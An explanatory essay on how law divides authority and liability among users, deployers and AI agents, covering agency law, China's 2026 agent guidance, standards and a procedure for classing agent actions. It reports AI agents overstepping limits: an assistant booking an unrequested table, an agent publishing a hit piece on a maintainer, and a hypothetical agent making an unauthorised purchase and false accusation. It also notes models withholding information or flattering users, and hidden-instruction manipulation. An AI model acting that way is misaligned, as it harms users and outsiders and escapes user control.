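# Who decides when an AI agent acts: how the law divides authority and liability between users, delegated actions and autonomous agents

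## What it means for software to act with someone's authority

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and carries out actions in outside systems. It can order groceries, move money between accounts, delete files or send an email in its user's name. A chatbot only answers questions. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers, give the example of planning a trip, where a generative system writes an itinerary and an agent also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other plans. They report that neither lawmakers nor researchers have settled on a definition of "AI agent".

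The law becomes relevant at the moment of action. Bad advice from a chatbot has no effect until a person acts on it, and that person can reconsider first. When an agent places an order, the shop may have packed it before the user knows about it.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how AI agents are usually built around a language model. The surrounding software lets the model split a large goal into steps, store what it will need later, and use other programs and websites. A request to arrange a holiday abroad then becomes a series of searches, comparisons, bookings and payments. Much of the legal difficulty arises because the user never spelled out most of these actions.

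### The parties, and three kinds of decision

The user is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The provider is the company that develops the agent, or the model inside it, and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent under its own control. A firm that runs a purchasing agent for its own stockroom is both deployer and user. The third party is an outsider affected by the agent's act, such as a shop, bank or stranger, who may not know that software is involved.

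What an agent may do depends on the type of decision. Only a human may take a reserved decision, either because the law requires it or because the user has chosen to keep it. The agent may carry out an authorised decision only with the user's permission, given case by case or in advance within limits ("reorder detergent, but never spend more than €20"). The agent takes an autonomous decision without asking, though the user may review and undo it later. China has written three such classes into a legal text.

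These boundaries are simple to state, but software can easily overstep them. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) recounts how the investor Jason Yeh asked a personal assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. The software booked a table, and Yeh ended up with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. Instinct was able to go beyond the search he requested apparently because the same access also allowed it to make bookings.

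*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the protocols now connecting agents to tools and to one another can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Authority depends on what one person has allowed another to do, not on whether a password works, and the law has old and detailed rules about it.

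### How one person acts for another

Those rules are the law of agency. The standard American version is the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a private body, organized rules made by judges. India put similar rules into its Contract Act in 1872, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

Agency begins only when one person, the principal, shows that they want another, the agent, to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. That control can be fairly loose. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands."

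Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent. An agent has it if, at the time of the act, the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. This authority can extend beyond the principal's literal words. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a principal who wants a document sent overnight, for no more than $100, to arrive by ten in the morning. One courier charges $95 and the post office $75. An agent with reason to distrust the post may still choose the courier, since nobody can list every acceptable choice in advance and this one fits what the principal wanted. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the authority given and may have to cover the extra $50.

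The law makes some acts non-delegable, and the American Law Institute states that an agent's performance of such an act does not count as the principal's. The reserved decision is closely related to this rule.

Apparent authority protects third parties who deal with an agent. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual and apparent authority both rest on a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal, but actual authority depends on the agent's belief and apparent authority on the third party's. A company that gives someone the title of vice-president of operations and matching business cards may have to honour a large contract that the person had no permission to sign. The principal must have done something to create the impression of authority; the agent's own claims are not enough.

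A principal who privately limits or dismisses an agent can therefore still be bound by what the agent does. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent whose actual authority has ended keeps any apparent authority for as long as the third party can reasonably believe the actual authority continues. If the third party did not know the principal existed, the principal cannot rely on secret instructions that gave the agent less authority than a third party who knew of the principal would reasonably have assumed.

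A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as a one-sided expression of assent to an earlier unauthorised act. It puts the principal in the same position as if the agent had held actual authority all along. Ratification depends partly on what the principal knew. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) summarises a US federal appeals court case about an unlawful advertising text message. The court found that one company had not ratified its agent's conduct because it neither knew of the violation nor had information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. Four other companies were not liable because the sender had never been their agent or claimed to be.

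In return for this power over someone else's affairs, the agent owes loyalty. Unless the principal agrees after full disclosure, the agent may not take a personal benefit from a third party, act for the opposing party, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else's purposes. Riedl and Desai describe an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the full sum and keep the difference, even if nobody forbade it. The duty is useful because no principal could write down every prohibition. The agent also implicitly guarantees to outsiders that its authority is real, and a third party who loses money because it was not can sue the agent.

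### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Agency law assumes two persons, and software is not a person. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on the subject, writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. A comment in the Restatement, quoted by Kolt, likewise calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which would make an AI agent a tool rather than an agent in the legal sense.

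The reasons follow from the doctrine itself. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent agrees to work under the principal's control. A program makes no such agreement. Nor can it owe anyone loyalty or care, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that those duties have to move to someone else, such as the deployer. A program also has no money of its own, so it could not pay $50 as the agent who overspent on the courier could. Punishment does not work either because, as Blycha and colleagues write, "you cannot put an AI system in jail."

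After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the submission remarkable and held the airline responsible. English lawyers start from the same premise. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, as holding that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them.

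Not all scholars agree. Kolt points out that the Restatement qualifies its comment with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support, from 2000. Matthew Scherer has argued that agency law already accounts for agents who use discretion and sometimes defy their instructions, a description that fits AI agents fairly well. Samir Chopra and Laurence White treat agency as a matter of degree, so the case for applying agency law to software grows with the software's autonomy.

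Simon Chesterman's objection to treating AI agents as legal agents is hard to answer. When an agent acts beyond its actual or apparent authority, the agent is liable and the principal is not. Applied to software, that rule excuses the user in exactly the cases where the program has run out of control, and it makes the program liable even though it cannot pay. Anyone who wants to call AI agents legal agents has to say who would be liable instead.

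Lawyers still borrow from agency law, because an AI agent's behaviour has to be judged whatever the software is called. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that an AI agent that takes consequential actions will in practice either comply with the law or break it. Lawyers can use agency law to ask what the user allowed, what the outsider could reasonably believe, and whose interests the act served. Kolt states explicitly that he uses it to analyse AI agents and does not examine whether it applies to them directly.

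Engineers have also started to test software against the duties of a human agent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, converts five of these duties into events that a program can check in a log. The software fails on loyalty if it binds the person to terms worse than their current limit, and on authority if it takes a binding step beyond its permission. The test also records how often the software reaches an agreement, but that figure measures none of the duties, because it includes agreements on bad terms.

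### What changes when the agent is software

Agents tend to know things that their principals do not. An employer cannot fully assess an applicant's abilities before hiring, or the quality of the employee's work afterwards. Kolt finds the same information asymmetry between users and AI agents. A user can seldom tell in advance whether a general assistant will manage a specialised task, and may not be able to tell later whether it did. The law therefore requires human agents to tell their principals material facts that the agents know or should know. But researchers cannot yet reliably establish what software "knows", and Kolt cites evidence that current models sometimes withhold information or flatter their users.

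His second concern is discretion. Suppose a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what to sell, whom to target and which methods are off limits. A human agent would have to interpret it reasonably and sometimes go back to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often, though every question takes up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

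Kolt thinks loyalty is a problem even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, because for-profit companies build the leading agents. An agent could use a person's confidential information to write personalised marketing or to train a new model. He describes the evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests as limited but growing. Delegation makes each of these problems worse. A human agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, whereas AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create helpers for itself.

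The usual remedies also assume that the agent is human. Commissions and fines work on self-interest, but software pursues whatever objective its developers gave it. They could program it to seek money, but Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, noted the irony that this would create the very conflict of interest agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also have nothing to do with motive. A customer-service agent that gives wrong answers in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence, which a bonus would not improve.

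Monitoring has different weaknesses. Agents may act too fast and too often for people to follow, and it is somewhat circular to ask people to check a system meant to outperform them. A second AI system could keep pace with the first but would have its own faults. Vogel cites some supporting evidence, the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. Such a list may make monitoring look worse than it is, because failures caught early are less likely to become public.

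Kolt's argument about incentives applies only to the software. The companies behind it do respond to money and reputation, and his own proposals partly depend on this. He wants more visibility into how companies build and run agents, liability spread among those who design, operate and use them, and agents that serve wider social interests as well as their users'. If penalties cannot change how the software behaves, the law has to penalize someone who can change it or switch it off.

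### What agency law still offers

Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a legal scholar at Georgia Tech, are more hopeful about traditional agency law. They agree that software is not a human agent and that penalties do not discipline it. But they note that computer science has usually modelled two parties, the agent and whoever sets its goal, while agency law has always included a third, the outsider the agent deals with. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which Riedl and Desai argue leaves out loyalty to the user and disclosure to the outsider.

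The loyalty problem arises because the company that runs the agent can give it instructions the user never sees. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the lower price, so by ordinary standards the agent was helpful and did no visible harm. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The design of current systems can allow this. OpenAI's published specification of February 2025, for example, ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's.

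Disclosure matters to the seller. A human agent who conceals the principal becomes personally liable on the contract, and so has good reason to name the principal. An AI agent has no such incentive. Riedl and Desai mention bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and no customer to pursue. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to reveal that they are software and whom they act for, and suggest that courts may come to hold developers liable for failing to do so.

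The two put a good deal of trust in existing online payment safeguards to handle simple mistakes. Sellers check that a buyer can pay, credit limits block extravagant purchases, and banks can often reverse a charge. This is the least convincing part of their case. Their own example of an agent that overstepped is a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. No credit limit would have stopped that purchase or Yeh's $200 fee, because a user normally authorizes far less than the card allows.

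### An invented example: Ana and the coffee machine

In a hypothetical case, Ana lets a shopping agent reorder household goods from two shops she names, spending up to €100 an order and €300 a month. One day the agent uses her saved card to buy a €1,400 coffee machine from a third shop. While seeking a refund, it posts a false accusation against the shop, which loses €3,000 in sales as a result. The purchase and the lost sales total €4,400, though Ana allowed the agent to spend at most €300 a month.

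Something close to the accusation has really happened. In February 2026 an AI agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, turned the change down. The agent responded by publishing a blog post that attacked him for "prejudice" (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still running and that no one had claimed responsibility for it, whereas in Ana's case everyone knows whose agent it was.

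Does Ana have to pay for the coffee machine? Her permission covered neither the price nor the seller, but the shop saw a working card and knew nothing of her limits. If she unpacks and uses the machine, has she ratified the purchase? Did she authorise the payment by saving her card, and if not, does the loss fall on her, the shop or the bank? The €3,000 raises different questions. Ana never saw the post, the company that runs the agent did not write it, and the company that built the model may never have heard of her or the shop. Does it matter whether either company could have blocked purchases from unlisted sellers, or whether Ana ignored a notification that would have let her stop the order? Should software have been able to accuse anyone in public on her behalf without asking her?

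## Sorting an agent's actions into three classes

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies made the division into three classes official policy in the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The bodies were the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planner) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between "decisions reserved exclusively for users, decisions requiring user authorization, and autonomous agent decisions", in the full translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and final authority over them, and agents must stay within what users have authorised.

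The user's ultimate authority limits what an agent can do autonomously, because the user must be able to learn of an action in time to reverse it. A user can restore a shopping list that an agent rearranged without asking, but not a folder it permanently deleted. Item 6 does not expressly exclude irreversible acts from the autonomous class, but including them would seem to leave the user with little authority over them.

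In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official explained the policy by saying that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions have led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The official also tied the document to a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027, and much of the document promotes agents in settings from factories to courts.

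To hold agents to their limits, Item 7 calls for rules and guardrails inside the software and for verifiable, traceable records of what agents do in key applications, possibly using blockchain. The right to know depends on such records, since a user who never saw an order go out can only check it against a log.

Item 11 grades the settings where agents work. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulator decide which uses to permit, and apply measures such as filing (registering the product with the authorities), testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, companies assess their own compliance, report information, and follow the rules of platforms and industry bodies. The two gradings can differ. For example, a hospital agent that reorders gloves makes a minor decision in a sensitive sector. A household agent that can empty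 a bank account probably falls under the lighter rules.

### Policy guidance, with binding rules still to come

The text of the Opinions does not support describing them as binding law, as some trade coverage does. Nair (2026), in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, reported that China had activated them on 15 July 2026 as one of "two binding regulations". The text has no start date or penalties, and it does not set out duties for named parties as a regulation would. Many of its items open with verbs such as "explore", "encourage" and "guide", and in the closing part the three bodies commit to coordinate, refine supporting policies and monitor progress. The official English notice, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the document "guidelines".

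The July date belongs to separate interim measures on AI services that imitate human personality and conversation. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, reported that those measures require safeguards against addiction, identity checks for minors and strict content review. Two large Chinese AI services announced they would close their personalised "agents" on the day the measures took effect. Some users objected that they were losing long-standing companions, which suggests that these products were quite unlike a purchasing agent. The shared word "agent" may have contributed to the confusion.

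Companies still have good reason to follow guidance from their regulators, and the authorities can enforce parts of it where other laws allow. More laws may follow because the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. For now, a user whose agent overspends would need a rule outside the guidance to recover the money.

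### What the Opinions leave undefined

Item 6 calls for a boundary on decision-making authority but does not draw one. It gives no examples of decisions in each class and no criteria for telling them apart, and it does not say whether the developer, the deployer or a regulator should do the sorting. Geopolitechs lists some of the resulting product questions, such as whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, email customers or submit government forms. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at the industry ministry, was therefore too generous in telling Ma and Zhang that the document "clearly defines the boundary of decision-making authority".

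Item 6 also does not explain how a decision authorised in advance differs from an autonomous one. In both cases the agent acts without asking at the time. The most useful distinction is that advance authorisation specifies a kind of act and its limits, so anyone can later check whether the agent exceeded them. Autonomous decisions need no such specific permission, so they must be minor enough for the user to correct afterwards.

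A single broad permission blurs this distinction. Ji (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* ("Who decides on data authorisation for AI agents?"), gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou the next morning and book a window seat. That instruction plainly covers the booking. A one-off, general authorisation, however, may not match the task the agent later performs, and its scope would be hard to establish in a dispute. Ji wants permission to be explicit and specific to a task. He also opposes the view of some Chinese lawyers that the agent needs consent from each app's owner as well as from the user. Item 6 does not address that question.

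### Standards and industry pacts

One of the more concrete Chinese lists predates the Opinions. In October 2025 the China Software Industry Association published a voluntary standard, *智能体行为安全要求* (2025) ("Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent"), for agents on phones, computers and wearable devices that work with other companies' apps. It states that an agent should not carry out operations affecting the user's property or personal safety. An annex gives examples:

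- making payments and transfers, or trading shares
- changing a password or closing an account
- giving consent or signing electronically
- deleting data irreversibly
- unlocking a door, safe or car

A second annex lists sensitive acts that the agent may perform if it shows a reminder and lets the user stop it at any time. These include placing an order without paying for it, sending a message or email, and posting a comment.

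Under this standard, Ana's shopping agent could have ordered the €1,400 coffee machine, but she would have had to pay for it herself and would probably have noticed the charge. The standard gives the shop less protection from the false accusation, because public comments are on the milder list. The stricter list covers harm to the user's own property and safety, not a stranger's lost sales.

Most of the work since May has concerned security and communication between agents. Seven national standards reported in June cover how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another, interact and use tools (Zhao, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*). They also provide for common identity checks and tracing, which helps with item 7. On 1 July the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released a guide for people and organisations that deploy agents (USITO, *TC260 Released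 Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*). From 29 July to 12 August it consulted on security requirements for interactions between agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*).

A planned mandatory standard could matter more. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (Yi, 2026) reported in July that the national standards authority had approved a plan to draft basic security requirements for agents offered to the public. The drafters are supposed to turn broad "red lines" into technical requirements that a laboratory can test, giving regulators a legal basis for market access and supervision. The standard would be a natural place to list which actions need the user's permission, though the announcement includes no commitment to do so.

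In November, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin and a government-affiliated research institute helped launch a self-discipline pact. Caijing's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) describes the pact as carrying out the Opinions' call for industry self-regulation. The pact's eight commitments cover matters such as trust, interoperability, security and users' rights, but none of their headings mentions the boundary between the three classes. For now, whoever sets up an agent still has to sort most of its actions into those classes.

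### A procedure for sorting

Recent proposals from engineers and lawyers contain most of what a sorting procedure needs. The procedure can have four steps, which are listing the actions, grading them, assigning each to a class, and deciding what would move it to a stricter class.

**Each action needs its own entry in the list.** *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that use people's online accounts, warns against letting one permission imply another. Permission to compare products should not automatically allow payment, and permission to summarise messages should not allow the agent to send them. Jason Yeh's assistant, for example, went from searching for dinner reservations to making one. The list should start from what the agent's tools and accounts make possible, because people tend to list only what they plan to ask for. Ana would have thought of groceries but might not have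 thought of public reviews, which an agent with a browser and her login can post.

**Each action needs a grade on four properties.** Reversibility covers whether the user can restore the earlier position, how quickly, and at what price. Yeh, for example, could cancel his table only by paying $200. Value means the most that one action can cost, and the total if the agent repeats it. The effect on outsiders matters because they never agreed to the user's arrangements and may not be able to protect themselves. Legal effect means the action creates, changes or gives up a right or duty, as a contract, consent or signature does. It needs its own grade because an act can bind the user without costing anything at the time, such as signing up for a free trial that may turn into a year of monthly payments.

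An action's worst grade should determine its class. Averaging the grades could class a defamatory post as minor, because it costs the user nothing and takes a second to delete. Deleting the post does not undo its effect on people who have already read it.

An action that scores low on all four properties can be autonomous. If an action could do real damage, a standing authorisation is enough when the user can state in advance the limits within which it would be acceptable. Otherwise, the agent should ask each time. Actions that are both serious and hard to undo are best reserved, as are any that the law assigns to a person, whatever their scores.

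**Decide what moves an action up.** *Delegation envelopes* offer a precise way to do this. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) uses the term for the set of actions that an agent may take without further approval. Inside the envelope the agent acts, at the boundary it asks, and outside it the agent refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. An action belongs inside only if it meets four conditions, concerning its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. Since software often has to infer whether the conditions hold, the paper also gives a version with probabilities. The agent may take action *a* if

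P(all four conditions hold for *a*) ≥ α(R(*a*))

where R(*a*) measures how serious the action is and α is the required level of confidence, which never falls as seriousness rises. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for an €8 bottle of detergent and 0.99 for a €90 order. An agent that is 95% confident Ana would want either purchase should buy the detergent and ask about the larger order. A reserved decision fits the same formula with a threshold above 1, which no degree of confidence can reach.

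The formula has two weaknesses. First, small risks accumulate. If an agent takes 30 actions a month, each with a 99% chance of being within its authority, the chance that at least one falls outside it is about 26%, assuming the errors are independent. A limit on each action therefore also needs a limit on the total, like Ana's €300 a month. Second, the formula relies on an estimated probability, so an overconfident agent can pass any threshold below 1.

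For that reason, hard limits should sit outside the AI model, where a mistaken estimate cannot affect them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the access it needs, enforcing this at the connection between the agent and each outside service, and authorising each action separately. It also recommends reducing the agent's privileges when the input is less trustworthy. For example, an instruction that Ana types deserves more trust than one the agent finds on a shop's web page.

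Only the user, or the organisation that set the limits, should be able to move an action to a less strict class. If the agent could do so, it would be granting itself authority.

### Sorting Ana's agent

Ana's limits of €100 an order and €300 a month at two named shops cover some actions but not others. The table shows one way she might sort eight actions. Another user could reasonably be stricter, and the law may reserve further decisions.

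| Possible action | Main consideration | Class | What makes it stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | Costs nothing and binds nobody | Autonomous | A site wants her login or personal data |
| Put goods in a basket | Ana can empty it | Autonomous | The shop charges to hold the goods |
| Reorder usual goods within her limits | Small contracts of a kind she has approved | Authorised in advance | A new product, or a price rise of over 20%: ask first |
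| Buy from an unlisted shop for up to €100 | Modest cost, unknown seller | Authorised each time | The seller offers no returns: reserved |
| Message a shop privately about a refund | Reaches an outsider and may affect her rights | Authorised each time | The shop proposes a settlement: reserved |
| Start a free trial | Costs nothing now but may lead to a subscription | Authorised each time | It renews automatically for more than a month: reserved |
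| Make a purchase above €300 | Exceeds a whole month's allowance | Reserved | Already in the strictest class |
| Publish a review or accusation | May harm an outsider and can spread beyond recall | Reserved | Already in the strictest class |

Under this division, only Ana could have bought the coffee machine. The refund needs more than one item on the list because the same accusation can appear in a complaint to the shop or in a public post, and the shop can answer only the complaint before anyone else reads it.

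This division need not take much of Ana's time. In a month with forty price comparisons, four ordinary reorders and two purchases from new shops, she would answer two requests. If the agent asked about all 46 actions, it would save her little work, and she would probably stop reading the questions. The software association's standard also warns against bothering users with too many notifications.

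### Five roles for the user

Other schemes grade the agent as a whole. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role the user plays:

1. An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
2. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
3. A *consultant* supplies preferences and expert advice while the agent takes the lead.
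4. An *approver* steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. An *observer* can read the log and use an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise change what the agent does.

Ana is close to an operator for large purchases and an approver for unlisted shops. Autonomous decisions, as the Chinese text describes them, don't fit the observer level well, because an observer who dislikes one action has to shut down everything, which falls short of ultimate authority over that action.

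The framework helps with the sorting because it treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's abilities and from what its tools let it do. A highly capable agent can still ask before every purchase, so Ana doesn't need to relax her limits just because a new model scores better on tests. An agent that can only use a calculator is harmless even if it runs all day without supervision. Ana can therefore protect a reserved decision simply by withholding the tool. If the agent cannot log in to the review site, it does not need to judge whether a post is appropriate.

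*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. A list drawn up beforehand reduces this problem, though it will never be complete. For unlisted actions, asking is the safest default.

The paper also proposes certificates in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed. The same condition is useful for people who sort an agent's actions themselves, since a new tool adds actions to the list.

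The proposed way of measuring autonomy is less convincing. Testers would first run the agent without help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent reached a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeded alone would count as fully autonomous. This comes close to measuring ability, which the framework is meant to keep separate from autonomy. A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A shopping agent could complete 98 of 100 orders correctly and still spend €1,400 on each of the two it got wrong.

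### A traffic light for the other side of the deal

The three classes regulate what happens between the user and the agent, and a shop cannot see them. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes an "authority traffic light" for EU contract law that would show outsiders how much an agent may do. The person or company behind the agent would choose a standard grade of authority in advance. People would see a colour, and other software would read the same limits from a digital certificate.

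Their example is the Air Canada chatbot. Under this scheme, the airline could have signalled that the chatbot could give information and sell ordinary tickets but had no authority to grant discounts. Customers would then have been on notice, and any discount the chatbot promised would have been void.

Red, amber and green therefore do not correspond to reserved, authorised and autonomous actions. An agent might ask its user before every purchase and still show a shop that it has full authority to buy. Under the proposal, limits that a user keeps private would generally not affect outsiders unless they knew or should have known of them. Ana's €100 limit would help her against an unlisted shop only if the shop's system could read it, or if it was obvious for some other reason that the agent had exceeded it.

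Hacker and Holweg would add a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with stronger safeguards. The list could include disposing of core assets, changing a company's structure, and making commitments above a fixed value, perhaps €1 million depending on the sector. They want a clear line because someone can manipulate an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in the text it reads. A limit that large would protect a company from catastrophe but is too high to protect a household, which has to set its own.

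### When authority shifts during a task

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, object that fixed categories cannot account for changes in how agents are used. The same model may summarise an article at one moment and support a medical decision the next. Control can also shift without any change to the software. Engin and Hand cite credit-scoring systems that began as "decision-support tools" and kept that official description, but gradually took over the decisions because human reviewers increasingly deferred to them.

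Ana's refund could go wrong in this way within an afternoon. The agent writes to the shop with her permission. The shop offers a €50 voucher if she drops her claim, so the agent is now negotiating over her legal rights. When the talks fail, the agent looks for another way to put pressure on the shop and finds a review site. If Ana had classed "get a refund" as an authorised decision, that label would have covered all of these steps.

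Engin and Hand would continuously track three things: who makes the decisions in practice, how far the system runs without supervision, and how responsibility is distributed. They would tighten oversight as a system approached certain thresholds. One is when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Another is when the system's recommendations become decisions, which a hospital could detect by recording how often doctors override the software.

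The best reply is to classify actions instead of agents or tasks. The refund then involves three decisions. Ana authorises the message, and she still decides on the settlement and the public post, however the agent arrived at them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches a similar view from the human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It argues that the deployer must be able to set the limit of automation for each type of decision, instead of fixing it once for the whole system, while the system uses live data to signal when a particular case needs a human to step in.

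Engin and Hand allow for this reply. They accept that categories remain necessary as regulatory anchors, and warn that rules which change too quickly also create confusion. Their model is the body mass index, a continuous measure on which doctors have drawn lines at 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". Ana's €100 limit is a similar line. Engin and Hand give less weight to another advantage of a fixed line, which is that both Ana and a court can tell whether the agent crossed it.

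Their objection about habit still holds. Ana may read every request carefully in January but approve them all within a second by June. Purchases from unlisted shops will then still be classed as authorised decisions, even though she is no longer really deciding. Sorting the actions more finely does not help. Engin and Hand suggest monitoring how often people refuse requests, but this works better for a bank or hospital than for a household. Suppose Ana would refuse one request in ten if she read them properly, and receives two a month. She would still have about an 8% chance of approving all 24 in a year, so a year without a refusal would be at most weak evidence that she had stopped reading them. A simpler safeguard for her is to let each standing permission expire after a few months, so that she has to review its limits before the agent can use it again.

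## Finding the decisions that the law reserves for people

Ana chose which decisions to keep, and she could loosen her limits at any time. There are other decisions she cannot delegate, because the law requires a human to make them however capable the agent is. None of the eight actions in her table is one of these, but they become common when an agent works for an insurer, a clinic, a public authority or a company's board.

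The older laws that reserve decisions for people do so by naming who must make them, such as a judge, a licensed physician or a "natural person". They never mention machines, so searching statutes for "artificial intelligence" finds only the newest rules. Anyone checking a proposed agent should therefore look up who the law requires to make each decision, which step triggers the requirement, and what happens if software takes that step anyway. The consequence may be a fine or a criminal charge, or the act may have no legal effect.

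### Professional judgement

American health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. California restricted the use of software in these checks through Senate Bill 1120, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect in January 2025 (Fenwick, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*). Under the bill, an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care for reasons based even partly on medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

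The law is less clear about whether software may approve a request. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which seems to include approvals. But that sentence refers back to a provision that restricts only denials and modifications, and another provision lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests. An insurer can therefore probably let an agent approve requests, as long as a clinician makes every refusal. It should be careful with requests that the agent sets aside, because the law also prohibits delay.

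The state regulator can impose an administrative penalty for each failure, though the section sets no amount. A wilful violation by a health care service plan is also a crime, according to the California Legislature's (2025) digest of the bill. When the insurer refuses care, its letter to the doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

Illinois went further with therapy. Its *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may produce a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. Ana's table would list the treatment plan as authorised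 each time and the therapeutic decision as reserved.

The legal definition of therapeutic communication may be broader than a deployer expects, since it includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. A clinic's agent may send appointment reminders, but if a client replies that she cannot face leaving the house, a comforting answer from the agent could break the law. The safe design is to pass her message to a person. Using AI to record or transcribe a session requires written notice and the client's specific consent, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

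After a hearing, the state's professional regulator can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. A company whose chatbot comforts people but is not presented as therapy might rely on the last exemption, but that would be risky because the Act defines therapy to include services that improve someone's mental health. The limits on delegation do not apply to physicians, because the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes them.

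### Public decisions

California lists what software may not do and leaves the rest open, whereas Germany bars its public authorities from fully automating an administrative act unless a legal provision permits it. An administrative act is an official decision in an individual case, such as a permit or fee notice. The rule is in section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Ludwigs and Velling date to 1 January 2017. Under the wording in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, the decision must also involve neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to order a shop to close. A margin of appreciation is leeway in judging whether a vague condition is met, such as a candidate's suitability for a post. Courts review that judgment only in part.

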